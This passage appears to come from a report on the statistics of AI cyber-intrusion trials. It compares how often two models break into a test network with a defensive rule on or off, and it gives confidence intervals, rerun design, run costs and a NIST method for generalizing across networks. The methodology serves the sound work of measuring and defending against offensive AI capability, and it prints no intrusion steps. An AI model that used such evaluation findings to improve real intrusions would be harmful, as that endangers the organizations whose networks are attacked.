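| First set | Off | A | 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| First set | On | B | 7 of 20 | 35% | 18% to 57% |
| Rerun | On | A | 8 of 20 | 40% | 22% to 61% |
| Rerun | On | B | 7 of 20 | 35% | 18% to 57% |

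(The intervals use Wilson's method for single rates and Newcombe's for differences, which work reasonably well with small numbers.)

The original gap can now be split into two parts:

75 − 35 = (75 − 40) + (40 − 35)

The first part, 35 points, is the drop in model A's success rate after the rule was turned on. Its interval runs from 4 to 58 points, so the rule probably made a real difference if nothing else changed between the two sets, which the control attacker would help confirm. The second part, 5 points, is the difference between the models against the same defense. The rerun made this comparison fair, but the interval runs from −23 to 32 points, so it can't show which model is better.

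Rerunning Model B is worthwhile even though it had already faced the new rule, because its first twenty runs came before A's rerun. A cloud update in between could have strengthened the defense against A alone. Alternating the new runs of A and B removes this problem.

The first set is still useful. It suggests how model A would do against the many organizations that don't have such a rule.

Rerunning is fairly cheap. The forty extra runs would cost about $6,700 at $168 per run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's range. Narrowing the interval for the difference to about ±10 points would take about 180 runs per model, or about $60,000 for both models. These figures exclude staff time and the range itself, which may well cost more than the runs.

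The intervals also apply only to this one network. In its 2026 statistical report AI 800-3, NIST shows how to estimate a model's "generalized accuracy", meaning how well it would do on similar questions beyond those in the test. NIST demonstrates the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks. An intrusion trial could treat networks much as NIST treats questions, but only if it used several. Four attempts on each of five networks would give a better idea of how a model does against networks in general than twenty attempts on one.
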